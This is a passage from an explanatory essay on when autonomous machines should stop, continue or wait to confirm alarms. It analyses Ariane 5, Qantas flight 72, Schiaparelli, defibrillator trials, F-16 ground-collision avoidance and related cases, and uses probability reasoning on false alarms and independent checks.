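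The critics' argument is strongest on fast roads, where a stationary car is itself a hazard. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, according to Exponent. A driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 37 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, and about 92 metres from 50. Hazard lights help, but a bend or a truck ahead can hide a stopped car until the driver is much closer than that.

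After a low-speed collision with people nearby, a car should usually stay still and call for help. On an elevated expressway, a car that has lost only its data link should usually keep going at reduced speed until it can leave the traffic. Both rules require the car to identify its location and the kind of fault it has. When either is uncertain, no default is safe, and the designers have to choose the response that does the least harm on average for that type of road.

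### Injuries per protective stop

To choose well between types of stop, designers would need to know how many injuries follow each type on each type of road. The existing evidence is mostly about crashes. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but a stop that harms nobody may never be recorded. Without the number of harmless stops, nobody can calculate the average risk of a stop.

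A single incident like the Wuhan outage can establish little about whether stopping is safe. If 100 cars stopped and nobody was hurt, the risk of injury could still be as high as 3% per stop, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Even that figure assumes the stops were independent, although they happened in one city on one night. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 independent stops without an injury.

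Comparing the safety of two responses takes many more stops. Suppose stopping in the lane injures someone once in 1,000 stops and pulling over does so once in 2,000. A study would need about 47,000 stops of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars made one needless stop an hour in total, it would take almost 11 years to produce all 94,000. Comparing the responses separately for each road type would take even longer, so companies would have to pool their records.

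Each record should include the road type, the speed of surrounding traffic, how long the car was stopped, whether anyone was hurt and whether the alarm proved true. It should also cover sudden braking, because Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Near misses, such as another driver swerving around the car, are more common than injuries and would reveal danger earlier.

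Even a large set of records could give a misleading comparison between pulling over and stopping in the lane. A car that can still steer pulls over, while one with a serious fault stops where it is, so stops in the lane would look worse partly because the faults behind them were worse. Companies could get a fairer comparison when they change their rules. If a software update lets a car continue to the next exit after losing its data link, and half the fleet gets it a month before the other half, then for that month the two groups will respond differently to the same alarms on the same roads.

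## Does a second source add evidence?

Engineers who want a machine to confirm an alarm before acting rely on the second source being right when the first is wrong. Others would have the machine act at once, because they doubt this happens often enough to justify the extra time and equipment. Both sides can cite real accidents, since a second source sometimes catches the first one's error and sometimes repeats it.

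The value of a second source depends on how often it agrees with the first when the alarm is true, compared with how often it agrees when the alarm is false. Call the ratio of those two probabilities r. Once both sources have signalled, the odds that the alarm is true are

odds after = r × odds before

In the first section's example, an alarm had a 9% chance of being true, or odds of about 1 to 10. Suppose a second source agrees with 99% of the true alarms. If it also agrees with 1% of the first source's false alarms, r is 99 and the chance that the alarm is true rises to about 91%. If it agrees with 10% of the false alarms, the chance rises to only about 50%, and if it agrees with half of them, 16%. If it agrees with 99% of them, the chance stays at 9%. Two very accurate sources can still share nearly all of their rare errors, and then the second source's agreement adds almost no evidence.

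### Two inertial units with the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Two inertial units measured its movement and the direction it pointed. One supplied the main computer while the other ran alongside as a backup. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

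Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after liftoff. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

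About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that holds whole numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion caused an error. The backup unit reported that it had failed and shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

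Each unit had raised a false alarm about itself, since its hardware was healthy and the calculation that went wrong no longer mattered. But the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It also treated a diagnostic pattern describing the active unit's error as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up and set off its self-destruct system.

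The specification required each unit to respond to any software error by reporting it, storing the details and stopping its processor. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced this rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because a damaged chip may keep producing plausible but wrong numbers, and the matching chip in the other unit is very unlikely to fail at the same moment. The designers also assumed software was correct until shown to be faulty, which left hardware damage as the only explanation for an error.

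This reasoning fails for design errors, because identical programs on the same flight will fail at the same value. All failures from such errors have a common cause, whereas engineers often assume that only a few per cent of hardware failures do.

The designers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against a trajectory, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

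The two shutdowns came so close together that they almost certainly had a shared cause. If each unit's hardware breaks once in 10,000 hours, the chance that the second unit will break within 72 milliseconds of the first, the length of one data cycle, is about 1 in 500 million. A designer could use this inference to keep a unit running when the other has just reported the same error.

The board went further and recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. This would probably have saved Ariane 5. But it also requires the receiving system to detect bad values, which the receiving computers on a Qantas flight failed to do twelve years later.

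### The 1.2-second filter on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings, or spikes. Many of them paired one measurement's value with another's label. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) could not establish what set off the fault. The ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA 7 October 2008* (2011) explains how the spikes got past the flight computers, even though the other two units worked normally throughout.

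For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three readings, which would have excluded the bad unit. The designers treated angle of attack differently because one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both sensors on the right could be wrong by a similar amount, making the middle reading wrong even though the left sensor was correct. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1 on the left with sensor 2 on the right, and used sensor 3 only for comparison.

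A filter protected this average. Twenty-five times a second, the computers compared each reading with the middle one of the three. If a reading differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight. To cover shorter errors, they stopped using new readings as soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much, and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

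A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the hold did. If a spike lasted more than a second, the computers rejected the unit. The filter failed only when one short spike started the hold and another was present 1.2 seconds later.

At 12:42 p.m. local time, the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. Two protective functions together moved the elevators by 10 degrees and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. In simulations that reproduced the recorded elevator movement, sensor 1 read 50.6 degrees at the end of the hold and sensor 2 read 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26.

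The sudden movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and hospitals treated another 39. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The aircraft had duplicate computers as well as duplicate sensors. Each flight computer had one channel that issued commands and another that monitored them. Both accepted the spike, but they sampled the data at slightly different times, so their results differed enough for the monitor to report a fault. A second computer running the same algorithm took over the elevators. Less than three minutes later, it accepted another false reading and pushed the nose down again, though less sharply.

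Airbus had introduced this version of the filter in the early 1990s, after flight tests revealed a problem with an earlier one. Airbus assumed the new version could cope with any fault in a single unit. The manufacturer of the air data unit had not identified repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail, so nothing prompted Airbus to test for them. The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours, which made it rare enough to meet the certification rules for an event of this severity.

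Airbus first told crews to switch off any unit that showed the fault. It then rewrote the algorithm. The new version still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds and has other checks on whether the three sensors agree. The manufacturer of the air data unit improved the unit's ability to detect the fault.

Qantas 72 therefore had two healthy sources that contradicted the faulty one, which is what advocates of confirmation ask for. Better or more varied sensors would not have closed the gap in the filter. The computers needed to check each reading against the other sources before using it, including the first reading after a pause.

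### A correct radar and a wrong attitude

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), carried two sensors that worked on different principles. One measured how fast the lander was turning, and the software added up these measurements to estimate its orientation. The other, a radar, measured the distance to the ground.

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and opened its parachute at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour. ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), describes what happened next in *EXOMARS 2016*. The opening parachute made the lander swing faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag to signal that it was saturated, or stuck at its highest reading. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander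 as turning steadily at that rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The resulting attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when they accepted the sensor, and the flag stayed up much longer. If the sensor's highest reading was, for example, 180 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would have added an error of less than 3 degrees. An error of 165 degrees would take about 0.9 seconds to build up. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

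The radar came on about a minute after the parachute opened, and it worked correctly. But a radar on a tilted lander measures a slanting distance, which the software had to convert to an altitude. In simplified form, the conversion is

altitude = distance × cos(tilt)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a correct radar distance of 5 kilometres would become an altitude of −4.8 kilometres, far below the ground. Although the radar was independent of the rotation sensor, the calculated altitude depended on that sensor because the software needed the attitude estimate to calculate it.

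The software compared the radar results with its own estimates of altitude and speed, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. This was a true alarm, but the designers had planned for only one cause, a faulty radar. They knew the lander could not land without the radar, so they had programmed the software to use its data anyway after five seconds. They had not considered that the attitude estimate might be wrong.

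Boeing's redesigned MCAS can switch itself off when its two sensors disagree, because pilots can fly without it. Schiaparelli had no such option. Continuing with doubtful data was better than stopping, but it was a mistake to continue without trying to work out which source was wrong.

The lander's estimated altitude was below ground level, which met the conditions for both releasing the parachute and stopping the thrusters. The thruster condition depended on an estimate of the lander's remaining energy, including the energy from its height. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander was then about 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

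Simple checks could have exposed the error. Tolker-Nielsen recommends software that rejects a negative altitude, or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in a second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not upside down, since an upside-down lander's radar would have pointed at the sky. The inquiry believed that the software could have used the radar to estimate the lander's tilt, and that the lander might still have touched down safely.

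A spare rotation sensor of the same type would probably not have helped, because it would have had the same limit and saturated during the same swing. ESA had planned duplicate electronics but dropped them because the project was short of money.

### Alarms caused on purpose

The false alarms on these three vehicles were unintentional, but if a machine stops on a single signal, anyone who can produce that signal can stop the machine.

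In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Cruise and Waymo. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. More sensors would not have prevented this because they would have detected the same cone, just as extra flame detectors would all respond to a welder's torch. A remote employee watching through a camera could have recognised the protest, but somebody at the car would still have had to remove the cone.

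Deliberate false alarms also reduce the share of alarms that are true. The first section's detector produced 0.99 true alarms and 10 false ones in 10,000 hours. If someone triggers it once a day, that adds about 417 false alarms, and the share that are true falls from 9% to about 0.2%. The reactor in that section should shut down whenever the chance that an alarm is true is above 0.1%, so it should still shut down each time. The operator would lose power every day while following the best available rule. Raising the threshold would be dangerous, so the operator has to stop the person from causing alarms.

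Voting gives some protection against intruders as well as faults. In a 2-out-of-3 system, an intruder has to control two channels to cause a needless shutdown or block a necessary one. If there are only two channels and both must signal a shutdown, controlling either one is enough to block it.

This protection depends on the intruder having to break into each channel separately. If the same network connection or maintenance computer reaches all of them, one intrusion may compromise every channel.

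In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were supposed to shut the process down if it became dangerous, but they shut it down while it was running normally. After one shutdown, engineers looked for an ordinary equipment fault, but a later one led investigators to the malicious software. The intruders probably had not meant to cause the shutdowns.

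The trips looked spurious from the temperatures and pressures, but something was wrong with the controllers. This supports prompt shutdown, because if the controllers had kept running normally, the intruders' software might have stayed hidden until the controllers failed to protect the plant when it needed them. It also supports investigating a trip with no apparent cause before resetting the system. A second controller of the same kind on the same network would have been a poor check, since the intruders could probably have reached it too. A spring-loaded relief valve would have been a better check because it opens under pressure and contains no software.

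### Four tests of independence

Designers can first check whether two sources work on different physical principles, because sensors of the same type can fail together. Two temperature sensors on one Space Shuttle engine did so during a launch in 1985. But to compare measurements of different kinds, a machine must convert one into the other, and an error in the conversion can affect both.

They should therefore also check that the sources share no estimate, by tracing each number back through every calculation to the sensors it came from and looking for any single wrong value that would make both sources wrong. On Schiaparelli, the trace would have led from altitude to the attitude estimate in one step. They should also look for shared clocks, power supplies and calibration tables.

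The third test is whether the two sources run different software. Even then, two teams that write separate programs from one specification may both reproduce its mistakes. If a second company had built Ariane 5's backup unit, it might have chosen a larger number format and avoided the error. But it would still have worked from a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory and required the unit to shut down after any error. On Qantas 72, the flaw was in the algorithm, so the second computer had it too. A language model that checks its own answer also fails this test, because the same model produces both the answer and the check.

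The last test is whether one outsider could corrupt both sources with the same access. Two sensors can use different operating principles and software but still receive updates from the same supplier, or sit where one person can cover both. Reactor designers already separate channels physically to protect against fire or flooding. This separation also helps against intruders if it extends to networks, passwords and maintenance tools.

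No two sources on one vehicle will pass all four tests completely, because they share at least the vehicle. The second source's value for a decision depends on how often it is wrong when the first is, and a design review can only suggest how often that happens.

### Evidence that a check is independent

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning. They ask engineers to list "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, and either answer each one with evidence or accept that it weakens the claim. For Ariane 5, a defeater might have been that both units would fail if any number in their shared software grew too large. Engineers would then have had to find out how large the numbers could get. The method depends on someone thinking of the right doubt, so Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a case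 against the claim and asking outside experts to review it.

Tests provide stronger evidence if they deliberately make the first source wrong and record what the second one does. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that feeding simulated flight signals to an inertial unit on the ground would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include real units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified. The units' good record on Ariane 4 was weak evidence because that rocket's trajectory could not produce the number that caused the failure.

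The tests should also vary the timing of errors. An engineer testing the Qantas filter could have simulated pairs of spikes, each lasting less than a second and starting up to three seconds apart. At 25 readings a second, there are 24 possible lengths for each spike and 75 possible gaps, or about 43,000 combinations. A computer could run them all in a few days, even in real time. The need for such a test is easier to see in hindsight, and the ATSB points out that nobody can test every pattern of inputs to a whole flight control system. But it considers a systematic search more justifiable for a small design change or a safety-critical function, and the filter was both.

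Operating records can then show whether the tests missed something. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its second source repeats no more than 1% of the first source's false alarms. It would need to record about 300 of those false alarms, with the second source correct every time. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a single machine running continuously would take 34 years to produce that many, while a fleet of 1,000 would take less than two weeks. But the result would cover only the kinds of false alarm that occurred in that time, which would leave out a fault like the one on Qantas 72 or an intrusion no one had yet attempted.

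Companies can learn more from rare faults if they also study the ones that did no harm. The air data unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006. It set off false stall warnings for about 30 minutes, but the filter worked and the flight path did not change. According to the ATSB, the industry did little at the time to track such faults unless someone removed the unit for examination. If engineers had recovered the data spikes from that flight and replayed them through the flight computers with different timings, they might have found the gap in the filter two years before it led to injuries.

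## What does waiting to check cost?

Besides shared errors, engineers who want a machine to act at once worry that the hazard may cause harm while the machine is still checking. Those who prefer to confirm first think the machine usually has time to check. Which side is right depends on how fast the hazard develops.

*Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (Becker, Neumair and colleagues, 2015) describes a parachute unit for small drones. If the drone tilts too far or descends too fast, the unit releases the parachute and cuts the motors in at most 140 milliseconds. The parachute needs 10 metres to slow the drone to 4.5 metres per second. A drone without thrust falls about 10 centimetres in 140 milliseconds but almost 5 metres in a second, so waiting one second to check would increase the height needed by roughly half.

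The design favours release in other ways too. A broken power switch sets off the parachute, and so does unusually slow software, which probably means a sensor has failed. Becker and colleagues concentrated on preventing missed emergencies because the drone is more likely to fail than the parachute is to fail after a needless release. The drone also lands gently, at about the speed of something dropped from one metre. But their fault analysis covers only crashes, and a drone that floats down onto a busy road can still cause an accident.

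### Putting a price on the delay

Suppose an alarm has a 9% chance of being true, a false shutdown costs 1, and a missed hazard costs 50. Shutting down at once costs 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 on average, and ignoring the alarm costs 0.09 × 50 = 4.5. If the machine had only those two choices, it should shut down.

Now suppose it can run a check that always gives the right answer, but a real hazard strikes during the check 2% of the time. The machine never shuts down needlessly, and it loses 50 only when the alarm is true and the hazard strikes early. The average cost is

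0.09 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.09

or about a tenth of the cost of acting at once. If q is the chance that a real hazard strikes during the check, checking is cheaper as long as

q < (1 − p) × C_false / (p × C_miss)

With these figures the limit is 0.91 / 4.5, or about 20%.

The limit falls sharply as the stakes rise. It would be about 1% if a missed hazard were 1,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, as in the reactor example. The limit also falls as alarms become more trustworthy, because waiting then prevents fewer needless shutdowns. If half the alarms were true and a missed hazard were still 50 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the limit would be 2%. An engineer who trips a reactor at once and one who makes a rocket wait for a second signal may therefore be applying the same rule to different numbers.

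Real checks are sometimes wrong. If this one missed 1% of real hazards and confirmed 10% of false alarms, the average cost would rise from 0.09 to about 0.23, which is still a quarter of the cost of acting at once.

The chance q that the hazard strikes before the check ends grows with the length of the check. If the hazard is equally likely to strike at any moment, q reaches 20% when the check lasts a little over a fifth of the hazard's average time to strike. For a hazard that takes ten seconds on average, that is about two seconds. Other hazards have a deadline, such as the last moment when an aircraft can still pull up. Waiting then adds very little risk until the deadline and a great deal after it.

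### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop checking. The tester takes readings until the evidence is strong enough in either direction, rather than fixing the number of readings in advance.

After each reading, the software calculates a ratio, L. This is the probability of getting the readings so far if there is a fault, divided by the probability of getting them if there is none. L starts at 1, and each new reading multiplies it. The software then applies two limits:

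confirm the fault if L ≥ (1 − β) / α

dismiss the alarm if L ≤ β / (1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of confirming a fault that does not exist, and β is the acceptable chance of dismissing a real one. If L lies between the limits, the software takes another reading.

With α at 0.1% and β at 1%, the upper limit is 990 and the lower is about 1/100. A reading that is three times as likely with a fault as without one multiplies L by 3. L is 729 after six such readings and 2,187 after seven, so the software confirms the fault on the seventh. At 50 milliseconds per reading, that takes 0.35 seconds. Five readings that are three times as likely without a fault as with one are enough to dismiss the alarm.

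Confirming a fault usually takes more than the minimum of seven readings, because readings seldom all agree. Suppose a reading indicates a fault 75% of the time when there is one and 25% of the time when there isn't. Each contrary reading cancels a supporting one, so the test ends when the supporting readings are seven ahead or the contrary ones are five ahead. Confirming a real fault then takes about 14 readings on average, or 0.7 seconds. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 27 for the same error limits. With the costs in the earlier example, a 0.7-second test is worth running if the hazard takes more than about three seconds on average to strike.

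The error rates apply to each test, so a machine that tests more often will make more errors. If it started a new test every half second, it would run about 170,000 a day, and an error rate of 0.1% would produce about 170 false alarms. The test works much better as a check on an alarm from another detector. A detector with one false alarm in 1,000 hours would then cause a needless shutdown about once in a million hours, provided the test's errors were unrelated to the detector's.

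Correlated readings invalidate the calculation, as they do for a simple persistence check. If a jolt holds a switch closed for 0.4 seconds, all seven readings record the same jolt and provide only as much evidence as one. L should be 3, but the software calculates 2,187. For an alarm that started with a 9% chance of being true, it calculates a 99.5% chance of a fault, when the correct figure is about 23%. Faster sampling makes this worse by fitting more readings into the same jolt.

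Designers can space the readings so that no single disturbance affects two of them, but if jolts last 0.4 seconds, the seven readings would then take at least 2.4 seconds. They can also study recordings of past false alarms and give less weight to readings that tend to repeat the one before.

### Defibrillators that wait

Cardiologists have tested longer delays in patients with implanted defibrillators. These devices detect dangerously fast rhythms in the heart's lower chambers and treat them with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. Fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers are usually less dangerous, but the device can misidentify them and treat the patient unnecessarily.

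In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings. None had previously had a dangerous rhythm of this kind. The table uses figures from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012).

| Setting | Delay at 170–199 beats a minute | Delay at 200 or more | Patients | Had inappropriate therapy | Died |
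|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 514 | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | No treatment, only monitoring | 2.5 seconds | 500 | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds, or 2.5 at 250 or more | 486 | 5% | 4.3% |

Both new settings greatly reduced inappropriate therapy, and patients fainted no more often. The death rates correspond to about 34 deaths with the old setting, 16 with the high-rate setting and 21 with the delayed setting. The high-rate setting cut the risk of death by 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 76%. The delayed setting cut it by 44%, but the interval ran from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase, so chance could explain the difference.

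The high-rate setting mainly raised the heart rate at which the device would act, so only the delayed setting tested a long wait. The trial is therefore strong evidence that waiting up to a minute prevents needless treatment, but weaker evidence that waiting saves lives.

Most of the treatments patients avoided were bursts of pacing. Inappropriate shocks affected only 4%, 2% and 3% of patients in the three groups, and chance could explain those differences. Appropriate treatment also fell, from 22% of patients under the conventional setting to 6% under the delayed one. Patients with the delayed setting did no worse, so the conventional setting was probably responding to many true alarms about rhythms that would have stopped without help.

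Nobody has firmly established why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology suggested that pacing itself might do harm, but described the results as a source of hypotheses for further testing. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues analyzed the trial's data again in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* because the cause was still unclear.

Other studies also support a longer delay. In the randomised trial ADVANCE III, some devices waited until 30 of the last 40 heartbeats were fast, and the others until 18 of the last 24 were, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. At 200 beats a minute, that means waiting at least 9 seconds instead of 5.4. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) report in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* that the longer wait reduced treatments by 37% without making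 patients less safe, and that such cautious settings are now standard. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a population study, found that inappropriate shocks fell quickly after doctors adopted longer delays and higher thresholds in 2013 and 2014, and that the devices still treated life-threatening rhythms. Better devices or care may explain part of the fall, because the study compared shocks before and after the change.

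Waiting has also harmed some patients. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the recommended settings for each manufacturer's devices after reports of bad outcomes in patients whose doctors had followed the earlier ones. They point out that a patient who avoids a needless shock never knows it, while doctors record in detail each case where a device failed to treat a deadly rhythm. Case reports therefore make waiting look worse than it is, and Stiles and colleagues give more weight to randomised trials and large registries. Engineers who study only accident reports have the same problem.

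A wearable defibrillator can use the wait to gather evidence. It warns the wearer before a shock, and a wearer who is awake can press buttons to stop it. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry of 781 wearers in which 22 people blocked 47 shocks this way. Recordings later showed that 24 of the 47 alarms were true. In those cases, the wearer had a sustained fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart but was well enough to respond. If the wearer doesn't respond, the shock is more likely to be needed, as with the unconscious pilot.

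Two lessons probably apply to other machines. The first is to match the wait to the speed of the hazard. The delayed setting allowed 60 seconds for the slowest of the fast rhythms and 2.5 seconds for the fastest. The second is to measure the final outcome, because counting correct treatments would have made the conventional setting look best.

Other autonomous systems may benefit less from a delay. Many abnormal heart rhythms stop by themselves, but a cracked pipe does not repair itself. A defibrillator also keeps monitoring the heart during the delay and can still treat the patient afterward, whereas a lander that waits too long cannot recover. The patients were all at risk of one well-studied hazard, while a robotaxi may need a delay for a fault that nobody has seen before.

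### The F-16 system that waits until the last moment

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, is designed to wait before it intervenes. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low deliberately and might turn off a system that interfered. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to do so. A system that could prevent 99.9% of crashes would prevent only about 90% if pilots had turned it off on one flight in ten, so one that could prevent 98% and always stayed on would save more lives.

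The computer repeatedly simulates its recovery maneuver, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. It takes over only if the path would touch that buffer, and it hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The designers needed to know how long an alert pilot would wait before pulling up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the designers did not count an automatic recovery that started inside that limit as a nuisance.

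Waiting helps check whether an alarm is false. A pilot may dive steeply on purpose, but the longer he goes without pulling up, the more likely it is that he is unconscious or hasn't noticed the ground. The system needs no extra sensor to get this evidence, and because the deadline for acting is known, it loses little by waiting.

Waiting to check leaves less margin for error. The student's aircraft fell more than 900 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds equalled at least 1,350 feet. An error in the map or in the aircraft's position would use up part of that distance. Pilots can choose smaller buffers for low flying, but these give less protection. The system also does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

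The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force F-16s crashed into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people.

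AFRL is judging its own product, but the claim is credible. De Sensi and colleagues warn that a correct defibrillator shock does not prove that the patient would otherwise have died, but an F-16 pilot who has not pulled up in the last second and a half is much more likely to have been saved. The count of saves does not include false fly-ups. However, other users have adopted the system, which suggests they find the rate of false fly-ups acceptable. It entered service on the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

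### Phantom braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars has the same aim but is harder to time, because a car has to recognise moving objects, sometimes in poor light, whereas hills are fixed and mapped. If the car brakes hard for a shadow or a bridge, which drivers call phantom braking, the car behind may hit it.

Waiting can also cause a collision when a vehicle is moving fast. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second needs about 56 metres to stop. If it detects a stationary truck at exactly that distance and spends 0.35 seconds on a sequential test, it travels another 10.5 metres before braking and hits the truck at about 13 metres per second (29 miles per hour). It could start checking when the truck is further away, but its sensors would then give weaker evidence.

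In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. It opened a similar investigation into Hondas that month and extended it to about three million vehicles in April 2024. Opening or extending an investigation is not a finding that the cars are defective. Drivers' complaints also don't show how often false alarms happen, because many go unreported and some complaints may be about justified braking.

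NHTSA's 2024 rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars covers both failures to brake and needless braking. In some of its tests the car must avoid a collision, and in two others it must not brake sharply as it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. These tests can expose a badly designed detector, but a car that passes them could still brake needlessly once in 10,000 miles, which is more than once a year for a typical American driver.

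### A first step that can be undone

When waiting is too risky, a machine can sometimes take a reversible first step, such as one of the milder steps in a graded response, and check afterwards. The crew of the International Space Station did this on 14 January 2015, when an alarm indicated a possible ammonia leak in the US section. Poisonous ammonia flows through pipes on the outside of that section to carry heat away. If it had leaked into the water-cooling pipes inside, it could have reached the cabin air.

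The six crew members put on masks, moved into the Russian section, which does not use ammonia, and closed the hatch. Controllers on the ground switched off non-essential equipment in the US section and studied the data. They found no sign of a leak and traced the alarm to a fault in a computer relay box. About 11 hours after the alarm, two of the crew went back wearing masks and tested the air. The others then returned.

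The crew lost most of a day's work in the US section because of the false alarm. If they had left for Earth immediately, they could not have come back when the alarm turned out to be false, and nobody would have been aboard to look after the station. By moving to the Russian section, they could still leave if necessary, because their return capsules were docked there.

In the earlier cost example, suppose a real hazard has a 50% chance of striking during the check. Checking without protection would then cost 0.09 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.25 on average, more than the 0.91 for shutting down at once. If a protective first step costs 0.1 each time and removes the danger while the check runs, the total falls to 0.1. The machine can then take as long as it needs to check, provided the first step keeps working.

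The first step must also protect against the hazard the alarm indicates. Retreating behind a hatch would have been a poor response to a leak in the Russian section, and a car that slows down to check its brakes gains nothing if the brakes have failed.

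## Do people judge alarms better than the automatic response?

The space station's crew could go back to the US section because controllers on the ground had other data to compare with the ammonia alarm. Engineers who want a person to make the irreversible decision are relying on people to check alarms this way. People did this successfully in two of five well-documented emergencies between 1965 and 2023. These cases became famous because of how they ended, so we can't use them to estimate how often people are right, but comparing them helps identify what a person needs in order to do better than the machine.

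### The clock on Gemini 6A

On 12 December 1965, Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford were in Gemini 6A on top of a Titan II rocket when its engines lit and stopped after about a second. An electrical plug had dropped out of the rocket's tail too early and started a cockpit clock that was supposed to start at liftoff. If the rocket had risen a few centimetres before losing its engines, it would have fallen back with about 136 tonnes of propellant in a thin metal shell. According to *Spirit of ’76*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Gemini programme, the ground rules called for the crew to eject.

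Schirra would have had to pull the ring that fired the ejection seats. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Riding the Titan II*, he recalls that a light in the spacecraft indicated liftoff and the launch team told him the clock had started. The light, the clock and the radio call probably all came from the same plug, so Apollo's later rule for manual aborts would have counted them as one indication. His evidence against a liftoff was that he had not felt the rocket move, and Stafford had not felt it either.

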